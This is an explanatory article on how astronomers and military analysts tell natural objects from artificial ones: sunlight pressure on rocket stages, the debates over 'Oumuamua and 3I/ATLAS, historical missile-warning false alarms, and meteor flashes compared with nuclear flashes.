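Davenport and colleagues describe one case that radar settled by luck. Astronomers had listed 2001 DO47 as a near-Earth asteroid. While the Goldstone radar in California was tracking it, the echo and the calculated orbit changed dramatically. The object was NASA's WIND spacecraft, which had made a course correction during the observation. A sudden change of course without any burst of gas or dust is about the clearest sign of an engine astronomers could hope for, but they can't identify a dead spacecraft this way because it can no longer maneuver.

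### The push of sunlight

Sunlight pushes on whatever it hits. Near the Earth's orbit the pressure is about 4.5 millionths of a newton per square metre, and it gives an object an acceleration of

a = P × (A/m)

where P is the pressure and A/m is the area-to-mass ratio, the object's sunlit area divided by its mass. A hollow rocket stage has a large area for its mass, and a rock has a small one.

A spent stage typically has a ratio of about 0.01 square metres per kilogram, so sunlight accelerates it by 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ metres per second squared. Thirty days is 2.59 million seconds, and in that time the stage drifts from the path that gravity alone would give it by

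d = ½at² = ½ × 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ × (2.59 × 10⁶)² ≈ 150,000 metres

or 150 kilometres. For a ratio of 0.0003, close to that of the asteroid 2009 BD, the drift is about 4.5 kilometres.

Seen from 10 million kilometres away, the rocket stage's sideways drift of 150 kilometres would shift its apparent position by about 3 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The asteroid's drift of 4.5 kilometres would shift it by only 0.09 arcseconds. Fedorets and colleagues put the accuracy of a good single measurement from the ground at 0.05 arcseconds, so the rocket stage's drift would be clear within a month, while the asteroid's would be barely measurable.

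For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the object absorbs all the light, although sunlight would push a flat mirror facing the Sun twice as hard. It also keeps the distance from the Sun, the direction of the push and the sunlit area constant, and ignores how gravity alters the drift as the two paths separate. Astronomers do not know the gravity-only path beforehand, so they have to estimate the orbit and the push together, and a slightly wrong orbit can hide part of the drift. Fedorets and colleagues needed about three weeks of data to detect the push on 2020 CD3 with confidence, and they say earlier studies took two to three times as long.

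| Object | Area-to-mass ratio (m²/kg) | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| WT1190F | 0.0118 | Space debris |
| J002E3 | 0.0079 | Probably the Apollo 12 upper stage |
| 2020 CD3 | 0.00065 | Natural |
| 2009 BD | 0.00030 | Natural |
| 2024 PT5 | 0 ± 0.00013 | Natural, probably from the Moon |

The ratios of the two groups in the table differ by more than a factor of ten, but the ratio depends on an object's size as well as its material. For a sphere of diameter D and density ρ, it equals 3/(2Dρ). A 10-centimetre stone with twice the density of water has a ratio of 0.0075, almost the same as J002E3. Astronomers therefore also need an estimate of the object's size.

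Micheli, Tholen and Elliott (2011), in *Detection of radiation pressure acting on 2009 BD*, used the push of sunlight and the object's brightness to estimate its density. With gravity alone, their best orbit missed one precise position by half an arcsecond, and including the push cut the miss to about 0.15. They estimated the diameter from the brightness, assuming that the object reflects 12 per cent of the light that hits it. Together, the diameter and the push gave a density of about 640 kilograms per cubic metre, which is low for rock but possible if the rock is full of holes. The Apollo 12 stage has a density of about 20. Even if 2009 BD were as dark as soot, it would still be much denser than the empty stage.

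Astronomers discovered 2020 SO in September 2020 and at first took it for an asteroid. The same push helped them identify it as the Centaur rocket stage that had launched the lunar probe Surveyor 2 in 1966.

### Why escaping gas can look like an engine

A comet can accelerate much more than the pressure of sunlight would cause. Ice on its warm side turns to gas and streams away, mostly towards the Sun, and the comet recoils in the opposite direction. A rocket engine works on the same principle, so acceleration alone does not prove that an object has an engine.

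The best-known dispute about such an acceleration concerns 'Oumuamua, which in 2017 became the first object from another star system that astronomers found passing through ours. It was about 100 metres in radius, varied greatly in brightness, and had no visible coma. As it left, it had an acceleration away from the Sun equivalent to 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ metres per second squared at the Earth's distance. If sunlight caused this, the formula above requires an area-to-mass ratio of about 1.1 square metres per kilogram, a hundred times that of a rocket stage. A sheet as dense as water would have to be less than a millimetre thick to have that ratio. Bialy and Loeb proposed in 2018 that 'Oumuamua might be that thin, perhaps an artificial sail.

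Davenport and colleagues report that later work did not support the idea that 'Oumuamua was a light sail. A sheet that thin should almost vanish each time it turned edge-on, and 'Oumuamua never became faint enough. Gas could have accelerated the object without carrying enough dust to be easily seen, and one proposal is that hydrogen trapped in water ice escaped as the object warmed. Nobody has confirmed the mechanism, and it is unsatisfying to rely on gas that nobody saw, but astronomers know that ice releases gas.

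Several objects in our own Solar System, called dark comets, also accelerate without a visible coma. They can cause a different kind of error, in which the catalogue lists one object as two because it returns somewhere other than where the software predicted. Taylor, Seligman and colleagues (2024) call this "misidentification" in *Strong Nongravitational Accelerations and the Potential for Misidentification of Near-Earth Objects*. It happened to one object that was listed as both 2010 VL65 and 2021 UA12.

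Taylor and colleagues gave simulated objects various accelerations and checked whether the Minor Planet Center's software could match new sightings to earlier ones. An acceleration of 2 × 10⁻⁷ metres per second squared along the direction of travel cut the number of successful matches to 38 per cent of the number with gravity alone, and ten times that acceleration cut it to 1 per cent. The same two accelerations, directed away from the Sun, left 95 and 75 per cent. Sunlight pushes a rocket stage outwards more weakly than in any of these four tests, so it would rarely prevent a match. Once astronomers had enough new observations to calculate a second orbit, the software linked about 80 per cent of objects however strongly they accelerated. A search of the existing catalogue found no further duplicates.

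### Is 2005 VL1 a lost Soviet probe?

Loeb and Cloete argue that one dark comet, 2005 VL1, is Venera 2, a probe that the Soviet Union launched towards Venus on 12 November 1965 and lost contact with in February 1966. They calculate that 2005 VL1 was at its closest to the Earth around the launch date and near Venus that February. They put the chance of a natural object reaching Venus at the right time at 1 per cent or less. The brightness of 2005 VL1 would also fit a shiny spacecraft of Venera 2's size.

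The orbits do not fully match. The path of 2005 VL1 is tilted by 0.235 degrees to the plane of the Earth's orbit, while the published figure for Venera 2 is 4.29 degrees. Loeb and Cloete say the difference is probably a measurement error, or the result of a manoeuvre or of Venus's gravity. Tilting an orbit by four degrees means changing the velocity by about 2 kilometres per second, far more than in an ordinary course correction. A close pass by Venus might have that effect, but they do not calculate whether this one did.

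The evidence from sunlight is also weaker than Loeb and Cloete suggest. They quote a negative value for the object's acceleration along the line from the Sun. Taylor and colleagues use negative values for acceleration towards the Sun, but sunlight pushes objects away from it. If the published value follows that convention, it differs from the push that Loeb and Cloete assume by about three times its uncertainty.

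The timing would be more persuasive if this object and this probe had been chosen in advance. The list used contains 14 dark comets, there are many lost spacecraft to compare them with, and a natural object, 2006 RH120, has already matched a launch to the day. Better measurements of the push on the object could settle whether it is Venera 2, which should have an area-to-mass ratio of about 0.01.

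### Radio emission

No known natural process produces a radio signal confined to a very narrow range of frequencies, so such a signal from an object in space would be the clearest sign of technology. The absence of a signal is much weaker evidence that an object is natural. The Voyager probes, for example, will run out of power and stop transmitting long before they approach another star.

Radio astronomers searched for artificial signals from 3I/ATLAS, the third known interstellar object, which the ATLAS survey telescopes discovered on 1 July 2025. *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* (Sheikh, Garcia Lopez and colleagues, 2025) describes observations with the Allen Telescope Array in California that began about 23 hours after the object was first reported. The team's software found nearly 74 million narrowband signals in 7.25 hours of data between 1 and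 9 gigahertz.

Nearly all of these had to be human interference, and the team used several filters to remove it. Dropping the most crowded frequencies left about 11 million signals. The object's motion relative to the telescope was changing steadily, so the Doppler effect should make a signal from it drift by about 0.15 to 1 hertz per second, depending on its frequency. The team allowed some margin for rotation and found about 2 million signals that drifted at a suitable rate. They then compared a beam aimed at the object with one aimed slightly to the side, since a real signal should be much stronger in the first. They inspected the last 211 candidates by eye and attributed every one to interference. They concluded that no transmitter stronger than 10 to 110 watts was operating in the range they searched.

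Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues repeated the test on 18 December, the day before the object came closest to the Earth (*Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope*, 2025). They pointed a 100-metre dish in West Virginia alternately at the object and away from it, listening at 1 to 12 gigahertz. Of 471,198 signals, nine appeared only when the telescope was on target, and all nine proved to be interference. This search would have picked up a steady transmitter of 0.1 watts, about a tenth of a mobile phone's power, from 270 million kilometres away. Both limits assume a continuous signal sent equally in all directions. Both searches would have missed a probe that was switched off or that aimed a narrow beam elsewhere.

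### The case of 3I/ATLAS

Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025) wrote *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?* soon after the object was discovered. They describe the paper as largely a teaching exercise and say they do not necessarily believe its hypothesis. They list nine considerations in favour of the hypothesis, which are shortened here.

| Consideration | Their estimate of the chance | Difficulty |
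|---|---|---|
| The orbit lies within 5° of the Earth's orbital plane, in the opposite direction | 0.2% | They chose this feature after seeing the orbit |
| The object is too large for an asteroid, at about 20 km | At most a millionth of that for 'Oumuamua | This holds only if there is no coma |
| It shows no sign of escaping gas | None given | Later observers found water |
| It passes near Venus, Mars and Jupiter | 0.005% | They chose the planets afterwards |
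| It is behind the Sun, as seen from Earth, at its closest to the Sun | 7% | This is not especially rare |
| That closest point is the best place to brake | None given | This is true of every object that passes the Sun |
| It came from the crowded direction of the galactic centre, which delayed its discovery | None given | They chose this feature afterwards too |
| It would need little thrust to reach Jupiter | None given | This follows from the close pass |
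| It would need little thrust to reach Mars | None given | This follows from the close pass |

From these, the paper builds a scenario in which the object is hostile, based on the "Dark Forest" idea that civilisations stay hidden because any other civilisation might be dangerous. In this scenario, the object could brake or release probes unseen on 29 October 2025, when the Sun hid it from the Earth. The best dates for a probe or weapon to reach the Earth fell between 21 November and 5 December 2025, which the paper offers as a test. It also says that an acceleration of about 1.2 millimetres per second squared, some 240 times that of 'Oumuamua, would suggest that the object was heading for Jupiter.

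The object itself did not come to the Earth. On 18 December, two weeks after those dates, it was still 1.8 times as far away as the Sun. Davenport and colleagues point out that an object moving at more than 60 kilometres per second would need a very powerful engine to slow down enough to orbit the Sun. A small probe that nobody detected is harder to exclude, but no observation requires one to explain it.

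When Hibberd and colleagues wrote, they could still attribute the fuzziness in early images to the object's movement during the exposure. Several teams cited by Davenport and colleagues then found evidence of a comet: a faint coma and tail, water ice in the coma, and hydroxyl, which sunlight produces by breaking up water molecules. This removes the third item in the table. It also removes the second because, as Hibberd and colleagues had noted, a comet would have a much smaller solid core, hidden inside the coma, and smaller objects should be far more common.

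Sheikh and colleagues, writing after 3I/ATLAS had passed the Sun, found no compelling evidence of anything unnatural about it. Jacobson-Bell and colleagues reached the same view after its closest approach to the Earth. By October 2026, its calculated path takes it about 12 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, well beyond Saturn and still receding. Its identification as a comet therefore depends mainly on telescope observations made while it was closer.

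### Why the improbabilities do not add up to a spacecraft

Three probabilities in the table still stand after the discovery of water: 0.2 per cent, 0.005 per cent and 7 per cent. Multiplied together, they give about one chance in 140 million. That figure is meaningful only if somebody says in advance which combinations of path, arrival date and direction of origin would suggest a spacecraft, because any exact combination is improbable, even for an ordinary comet.

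The planetary figure shows how much this matters. Hibberd and colleagues kept the orbit fixed and calculated how often an object arriving at a random time would pass as close to each planet as this one did. They got 5.5 per cent for Venus, 4.0 for Mars and 2.2 for Jupiter, and the product is 0.005 per cent, or one in 20,000. However, other combinations could have given an equally small product, such as a closer pass by Venus and a more distant one by Jupiter. Counting all such combinations for these three planets raises the chance to about 0.3 per cent. The paper could also have featured any three of the eight planets, and the chance that at least one set of three would give a product this small is about 4 per cent, or one in 26. "Near" is also a generous description of the pass by Venus, which was at 0.65 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

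The estimate of 0.2 per cent for the tilt of the orbit has a similar problem, because it covers only orbits that run opposite to the Earth's. An equally flat orbit in the same direction as the Earth's would have been at least as striking, since it would have made the planets easier to visit. Including such orbits doubles the chance.

Even a real coincidence favours a spacecraft only if a spacecraft would be more likely than a comet to produce it. The spacecraft scenario is too flexible to establish this. It attributes the close pass by Mars to interest in the planet and the distant pass by the Earth to caution, so it could have explained either distance. A comet, by contrast, should release water as it warms, and this object did.

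The answer also depends on how common probes are among interstellar objects. Suppose that one interstellar object in a million were a probe, and that a probe were a thousand times as likely as a comet to follow a path like this. By Bayes' rule, which combines the two figures, the object would still be about a thousand times as likely to be a comet, even without counting the water as evidence. Both figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. But anyone who concludes from the path that the object is probably a probe has to assume that probes are fairly common, and the path is not evidence of that.

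Astronomers know of only three interstellar objects, too few to show what a normal one looks like. Davenport and colleagues cite a forecast that the new Rubin Observatory in Chile will observe between six and 51 more over ten years. They propose checking each one for the same kinds of anomaly, such as a sudden acceleration without a rise in cometary activity. If astronomers agree on those criteria before the next object arrives, a match will be much harder to dismiss as coincidence.

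## Which natural and harmless objects have set off missile warnings?

Crews at missile-warning sites have had minutes to work out what their sensors detected, while astronomers had months to work out what 3I/ATLAS was. At least five times between 1960 and 1995, something harmless forced these crews or their commanders to consider whether an attack had begun. The causes were the Moon, a burst of radio noise from the Sun, something falling out of orbit, sunlight on clouds and a research rocket.

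### The Moon, October 1960

The Moon set off the Thule radar only a few days after the radar came into use. Ray gives 1 October 1960 as the date it first became usable for warning. At the time of the false alarm, the site's tracking radar was not ready, and the Air Force did not declare the warning radar ready for automatic operation until 30 January 1961.

The radar misjudged the Moon's distance. Thule's search radars had an estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles, or about 4,600 kilometres, and an echo from that distance returns in 31 milliseconds. The Moon's echo takes about 2.6 seconds. A simple pulse radar sends identical pulses, so nothing in an echo shows which pulse produced it. The radar measures the delay from the latest pulse, which gives the right distance only if the echo arrives before the next pulse leaves.

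The weapons-reference site ArmsNet lists the radar's pulse rate as 27 a second. The figure may describe a version that the Air Force installed in 1971, but it fits the range of the original, because it leaves 37 milliseconds between pulses. The greatest distance that the radar can measure without ambiguity is then

R = c/(2f) = 300,000/(2 × 27) ≈ 5,550 kilometres

where c is the speed of light in kilometres per second and f is the pulse rate.

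The Moon's average distance is 384,400 kilometres. By the time an echo returns from there, the radar has sent 69 more pulses, the last of them about 9 milliseconds earlier. Timed from that pulse, the echo would seem to come from an object about 1,330 kilometres away. In the lower of Thule's two beams, 3.5 degrees above the horizon, that object would be about 220 kilometres up, a plausible height for a missile. The Moon's true distance varies by tens of thousands of kilometres, so its apparent distance could have been anything up to the 5,550-kilometre limit.

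Echoes from as far away as the Moon are normally too weak to matter, but the Moon is enormous. Although it reflects only about 7 per cent as much radar energy as a perfect reflector of its size, its radar cross-section is more than 600 billion square metres. Its echo should be roughly 10,000 times as strong as that of a one-square-metre object at the edge of the radar's range.

The Moon did not move like a missile. Its distance from Thule changes at less than 200 metres per second, slower than an airliner. Ray reports that the alarm came first from the lower beam and 20 minutes later from the upper one, while a missile would cross the gap in about a minute. Even 20 minutes is surprisingly short, because the Moon climbs no more than about 3.5 degrees an hour at Thule's latitude. The echo was probably strong enough to register at the edges of the beams, which would have shortened the interval.

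McManus, the former Thule technician, explains in *BMEWS* that the alarm sounded because the number of returns overwhelmed the system, even though their angles, speeds and Doppler shifts did not match the computers' model of a threat. He adds that NORAD shut the doors of its Cheyenne Mountain headquarters for several hours while analysts looked for the cause. The story about the doors is doubtful, because Ray places the operations centre at Ent Air Force Base and NORAD did not move into the mountain until 1966. McManus worked on the tracking radar, which Thule did not have until 1961, so he was probably repeating what colleagues had told him. Ray does not say how long the analysts took.

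Ray's official history does not support the claim, found in many retellings, that the computers reported an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. He lists what the NORAD displays showed, including the calculated launch and impact areas, the minutes until the next impact, a threat summary index, signs of jamming and the alarm level, and he does not describe any of these as a probability. The nearest number in his history is a planned 99 per cent capability to detect a missile raid. That is the chance that an attack would set off an alarm, which is different from the chance that an alarm means an attack. The 99.9 per cent figure may appear in some other document.

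Engineers at RCA, the radar's main contractor, solved the problem with a device that technicians called the "Moon Gater". According to McManus, it shifted the receiver's frequency every second and a half when the Moon was due to rise in front of the radar. A missile's echo returns within 31 milliseconds, so it nearly always arrives before the next shift. The Moon's echo arrives after at least one shift, when the receiver is tuned to a different frequency. In July 1961, engineers also modified the computers at Thule and the Alaskan site to stop satellites from setting off alarms.

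### A solar radio burst, May 1967

On 23 May 1967, all three American missile-warning radar sites, in Greenland, Alaska and England, suffered heavy interference at once. Officers at NORAD thought it looked like jamming, which an enemy might well use to blind the radars before attacking. The interference came from a huge solar flare. Delores Knipp and colleagues reconstructed the episode in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (2016), partly from the recollections of retired officers.

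During the flare, the Sun gave off thousands of times as much radio energy as usual at the frequencies these radars used. It was above the horizon at all three sites, and the receivers picked up its emissions along with the echoes. If noise in a receiver becomes 1,000 times as strong, an echo must also be 1,000 times as strong to stand out. Because echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, the radar's range then falls by a factor of 5.6. A radar that could normally detect a given missile at 4,600 kilometres would detect it only within about 820 kilometres.

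The Air Force had already prepared the radars against jamming. Ray records that between December 1961 and May 1962 it fitted each site with a noise monitor, a test generator and a jamming simulator. A noise monitor can show that interference has increased, but someone still has to find its source.

Knipp and colleagues say that the Air Force began to ready more aircraft. A small group of its solar forecasters at NORAD had been watching the flare and told commanders about it in time to stop the preparations. The forecasters could do this quickly because they had separate observations of the Sun. Staff with only the radar data would have had to wait for the interference to fade. The Air Force later expanded its monitoring of the Sun.

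The Sun raised the noise level on the radars rather than appearing as a missile, as the Moon had. The radars registered the noise correctly, but people wrongly attributed it to the Soviet Union.

### A falling object, October 1979

Before dawn on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported a submarine-launched missile "with high confidence". The radar, at Mount Hebo in Oregon, predicted an impact in the sea 150 nautical miles off the coast. Odom found it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat its confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

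The duty officer in the Pentagon considered calling a more serious conference that would have brought in Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense. He decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The alarm was over within minutes, although nobody yet knew what had caused it.

The suspected cause of the warning was a piece of space debris about to re-enter the atmosphere. Such an object can look like a missile when a radar tracks it only briefly. Odom mentioned that another radar, PARCS, had also reported a track with high confidence a few weeks earlier. PARCS watches for intercontinental missiles in the last part of their flight. It had tracked the object accurately, but the object was space debris whose orbit was decaying.

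Two days later, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling Soviet object a "less probable" cause of the Mount Hebo warning. The software was supposed to tell such objects from missiles. Odom also reported no sign of a malfunction and warned that the cause might never be known.

A year later, Hart and Goldwater attributed the alarm to a falling rocket body. They may have had the results of a longer investigation, but their public report gives no evidence for this explanation. It is still the best one available, though it is less certain than most later accounts suggest.

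Odom noted only that the Air Force would replace the old radar with a newer type, PAVE PAWS. He described no repair to the software.

### Sunlit clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a warning computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The Soviet Union had put its warning satellites on full duty only about a year earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the shift.

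The satellites looked past the edge of the Earth to keep sunlit clouds out of view, but this worked only for low enough clouds. If the designers allowed for cloud tops at 10 kilometres, the top 3 kilometres of a cloud that reached 13 kilometres would reflect sunlight in a part of the view that should have been dark.

The Sun also had to be in the right place. Midnight in Moscow is afternoon in the western United States, so the clouds over the missile fields were in full daylight. The Sun was to the south or south-west of the clouds, and the satellite was low in the sky to the north. Ice crystals scatter much more light forwards than backwards, so sunlight that hit the high clouds could continue towards the satellite. The alarm came within three days of the autumn equinox. This alignment was brief because the Sun's position changes with the season and the satellite's with the hour, so engineers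 could have tested the system for months without encountering it.

The computer identified the bright points as missile launches and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that he didn't expect the United States to start a war with only five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that operators who checked the satellite's images could not see a missile. He also said he had not been sure the alarm was false.

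Petrov decided within minutes, but outside confirmation took longer. Soviet ground radars could detect an incoming missile only during about the last ten minutes of its flight. Before then, the crews' radar screens would have been empty even in a real attack, so an empty screen became strong evidence that there were no missiles only after that point.

Investigators traced the alarm to the reflected sunlight. The Soviet Union changed the software and later added geostationary satellites, which view the same places from a different angle. A cloud that reflects sunlight toward one satellite is unlikely to reflect it toward the other at the same moment.

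Podvig, who has studied the Soviet warning system in detail, has argued that the popular account of Petrov single-handedly preventing a nuclear war overstates his role. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. He reported to officers who could consult other sources, and people well above them would have decided whether to retaliate. Russia's mission to the United Nations argued similarly in 2006 that neither side would have used nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single system. The mission had an interest in making Soviet forces look safe, but Podvig's argument does not rely on its statement.

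Petrov's judgement still mattered because it spared senior officers from having to decide how to respond to a false report. Relations with the United States were very bad that month, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, the officers would have had to decide what to do before radar could help them check the report. They might well have waited, and the available evidence doesn't show that he was the last barrier to a launch.

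### A research rocket, January 1995

In January 1995, a Russian warning radar on the Kola Peninsula detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the radar crew reported a possible missile. The rocket was a four-stage Black Brant XII that climbed to about 1,450 kilometres. It separated into several objects as its stages burned out and fell away, as a missile does when it drops its boosters.

Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crew. The crew's report went up the chain of command and activated the electronic briefcase through which President Boris Yeltsin could authorise a nuclear strike. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used it for the first time.

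Crews established within a few minutes of tracking that the rocket was flying away from Russia. It came down near Svalbard about 24 minutes after launch. The older Russian satellites watched only the American missile silos, so they could not have identified the rocket, but they could have shown whether a larger American attack was following it.

Russia and Norway revised their procedures for passing on launch notices. This was a sensible fix because the radar had measured the rocket correctly, but the crew lacked information that other parts of the Russian government had.

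Forden includes the 1995 alarm among four occasions since the late 1970s on which American or Russian missile crews came close to launching. How close they came is open to dispute. Hart and Goldwater deny that the United States was in any way close to unleashing nuclear war during the June 1980 alarm, which is also on his list. The activated briefcase in 1995 shows that Russian commanders took the report seriously, but not that Yeltsin was inclined to fire.

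### How many alarms there were

Official American figures for false alarms range from seven in almost 18 years to thousands in 18 months, because they count different things.

The low figure comes from *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (Brzezinski, 1978), a memorandum to President Carter. Brzezinski reported seven false alarms between the start of the Thule system in 1960 and March 1978, the most recent in December 1976. In all seven cases, NORAD's commander had reported "no" confidence in the warning. Brzezinski did not define "false alarm", but he must have used the term narrowly, because Ray describes several kinds of false report in the system's first year.

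The high figure comes from Hart and Goldwater's count of the conferences that command posts held to evaluate sensor data. The table shows the available figures for 1978 to 1980.

| Period | Routine display conferences | Display conferences about possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 21 June 1978 | Not given | Not given | 3 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1 January to 30 June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 | 2 |

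For 1977, Brzezinski's memorandum implies there were no false alarms by his definition, but it does not count conferences. The 1978 figure comes from *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978), which describes that year's third threat assessment conference. The conference lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer mistake in the PARCS system. Odom thought an attack had been very unlikely from the start. PARCS comes near the end of the warning sequence, so other sensors should have detected a real attack first.

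In March 1978, Brzezinski told Carter that the last false alarm had been in 1976, but by 21 June there had been three threat assessment conferences that year. Either the first two took place after his memorandum, or he did not count their causes as false alarms. A real missile on a harmless flight can lead to such a conference. A Soviet training launch did so in March 1980, although Odom writes in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that launches from that site are "not unusual".

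The routine conferences rose from about four a day in 1979 to almost 12 a day in the first half of 1980. An unknown number of these were about changes to the sensors themselves, so the rise does not necessarily mean that the sensors were picking up more harmless objects. Conferences about possible threats are a better guide to worrying detections. They rose from about one every five days to one every two and a half days, but the senators do not explain why.

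The conference counts are also a poor guide to equipment faults. NORAD representatives told the senators that a computer or communications fault might produce false information two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no record of these incidents before June 1980. The training tape of November 1979 and the failed chip of June 1980 were faults of this kind, and no object set off either warning. However, the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) attributes the November 1979 warning to test software rather than to a tape that someone loaded by mistake.

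### Did the designers fail to foresee these objects?

All five alarms seem to have come from objects or alignments that the warning systems' designers had not expected. The Moon is the clearest example. In November 1957, the Air Force required the Thule system's radars to reject false alarms from meteors and "atmospheric phenomena". Ray's summary of the requirements does not mention the Moon. It does not mention satellites either, but that omission is easier to understand because the first satellite had been launched only a month earlier.

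The 1983 alarm fits the pattern in a narrower sense. Soviet designers had planned for sunlit clouds, but not for this combination of high cloud, season and viewing angle. In 1967, the Air Force had planned for radio noise, but mainly from an enemy.

The other two cases fit less well. Odom's memorandum shows that the designers of the Mount Hebo software expected it to handle falling space objects, so if a rocket body caused the alarm, the software failed at a task it was designed for. In 1995, the Norwegians foresaw that their rocket might worry Russia and sent a warning, but it was not delivered properly.

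The false alarms that become known are a biased sample. If designers foresee a harmless object and write software that rejects it, there is no alarm. The alarms that reach senior officers therefore tend to have unexpected causes, even if the designers anticipated nearly everything. These alarms show where the remaining errors come from, but not how good the designers were at predicting errors.

Governments have also released only part of the record, often decades late. The Soviet alarm of 1983 became public in the 1990s, when a retired general described it in his memoirs. Odom's memoranda on Mount Hebo were secret until 2013, and the 1967 episode became widely known only in 2016. The National Security Archive says it "remains to be learned" whether there were significant American incidents in the years after the Cuban missile crisis. It also cites Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who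 studied nuclear command, who said that American warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures. The two well-known alarms from Soviet and Russian sensors are unlikely to be the only ones.

Public evidence shows that unforeseen objects and alignments have caused some of the most serious alarms, but not what share of all false alarms they cause. The 147 American conferences about possible threats in 1979 and early 1980 would be a much better sample for estimating that share, but Hart and Goldwater's public report gives causes only for the four alarms that went further.

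## Can an exploding meteor be mistaken for a nuclear weapon?

A large meteor can look like a nuclear weapon that has already exploded, whereas the alarms of 1960 to 1995 concerned weapons that seemed to be on their way. An asteroid a few metres across usually breaks up within seconds of hitting the atmosphere. It arrives so fast that it can release as much energy as a small nuclear bomb, producing a flash bright enough for satellites to detect and a shock wave that people hear on the ground.

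An exploding meteor, or bolide, crossed the coast of Massachusetts in daylight on 30 May 2026 and ended over Cape Cod Bay. *Radar and Infrasound Observations of the 2026 May 30 Cape Cod Bay* (2026) gives its light as 4.21 × 10¹¹ joules and its total energy as 1.1 kilotons, based on data from US government sensors. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, or 4.184 × 10¹² joules, so about 9 per cent of the meteor's energy came out as light. A nuclear bomb in the lower atmosphere gives off about 35 per cent of its energy as light and heat. Analysts therefore have to know what exploded before they can convert its brightness into kilotons.

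### Why a nuclear flash has two peaks

A nuclear explosion releases much of its energy as X-rays. Dense air absorbs them within a few metres and becomes a fireball at millions of degrees. The fireball drives a shock wave outwards, which compresses the air in front of it until that air glows too. This glowing shell produces the first peak in brightness, in less than a thousandth of a second for a small bomb.

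The shell cools and dims as it expands. It is still opaque and blocks light from the much hotter gas inside, so the brightness falls to a minimum after roughly a hundredth of a second. As the shell cools further, it turns transparent. Light from the interior escapes, and the brightness climbs to a second, longer peak, then fades as the whole fireball cools.

Glasstone and Dolan's *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1977), the standard American handbook, gives the time of the second peak as

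t = 0.0417 × W^0.44 seconds

where W is the bomb's energy, or yield, in kilotons. A 12-kiloton bomb reaches its second peak after about 0.12 seconds and a one-megaton bomb after about 0.87. The timing shows the yield even if cloud dims the flash. Satellites measure it with a bhangmeter, a light sensor fast enough to record both peaks.

The two-peak pattern depends on dense air. Above roughly 30 kilometres, the air is too thin to form an opaque shell, and the peaks merge into one. For explosions that high, satellites can detect X-rays and gamma rays instead, since little air is there to absorb them.

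### How a meteor's flash differs

A meteor glows because it heats the air ahead of it and its own surface vaporises. It brightens as it reaches thicker air, and flares when it breaks up and exposes more surface. The whole process takes seconds. On 23 July 2001, several military satellites recorded a fireball over the eastern United States that lasted more than three seconds. The U.S. Air Force's *Detection of Bolide* (2001) reports that analysts examined how the flash brightened and faded and found it to be "non-nuclear".

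A meteor's brightness can peak more than once. *Bolide infrasound signal morphology and yield estimates* (2025) describes security-camera footage of a 2016 fireball over Arizona with what appear to be three flares. Chow and Brown (2026), in *Decameter-sized Earth Impactors*, fitted a break-up model to the recorded brightness of 13 asteroids about 10 metres across. Their results suggest that such asteroids fragment in two phases, first when the pressure of the oncoming air reaches 0.04 to 0.09 megapascals and again when it reaches about 1 to 4 megapascals.

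Those pressures give a rough idea of the timing. At 20 kilometres per second, an asteroid meets a pressure of 0.06 megapascals at a height of about 65 kilometres and 2 megapascals just below 40. If it descends at 45 degrees, it takes nearly two seconds to travel between those heights. The two peaks of a 12-kiloton bomb are only about an eighth of a second apart. Software that only counted peaks could mistake a meteor for a bomb, so it has to time them as well. The American sensors take 333 readings a second, according to Chow and Brown, which gives about 1,000 readings of a three-second meteor but only about three in the time a small bomb would take to pass through its first peak and its minimum.

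A meteor also leaves a track before it bursts. Infrared satellites followed the July 2001 fireball from a height of 82 kilometres down to 32, according to a notice carried by SpaceNews. The coordinates in the notice imply a path about 150 kilometres long, descending at a shallow angle. A bomb dropped from an aircraft leaves no such track. A missile warhead streaks through the atmosphere too, but more slowly, and a warning satellite should have detected the heat of its launch.

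### Sound and radioactive debris

Infrasound provides a separate but slow check. Silber, Le Pichon and Brown (2011) found that 17 stations of the international network that monitors for nuclear tests detected an asteroid exploding over Indonesia on 8 October 2009. The sound would have taken about 16 hours to reach the most distant station, 17,500 kilometres away. Silber and colleagues estimated the energy at 8 to 67 kilotons, most likely 50. The satellite estimate, which became public several years later, was 33 kilotons, according to *Perspectives and challenges in bolide infrasound processing and interpretation* (2024).

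A meteor makes sound along a path tens of kilometres long, while a bomb makes it at one point. Nearby stations can use that difference to tell them apart. Over long distances, the atmosphere spreads out the signal so much that infrasound is better at showing an explosion's location and size than its cause.

Radioactive debris is the most conclusive evidence of a nuclear explosion. Splitting uranium or plutonium creates substances such as iodine-131, which a meteor does not produce. But the wind may take days to carry the debris to a detector, and rain may wash it out on the way, so finding none in the first few hours is only weak evidence against a nuclear explosion.

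### The Mediterranean flash of June 2002

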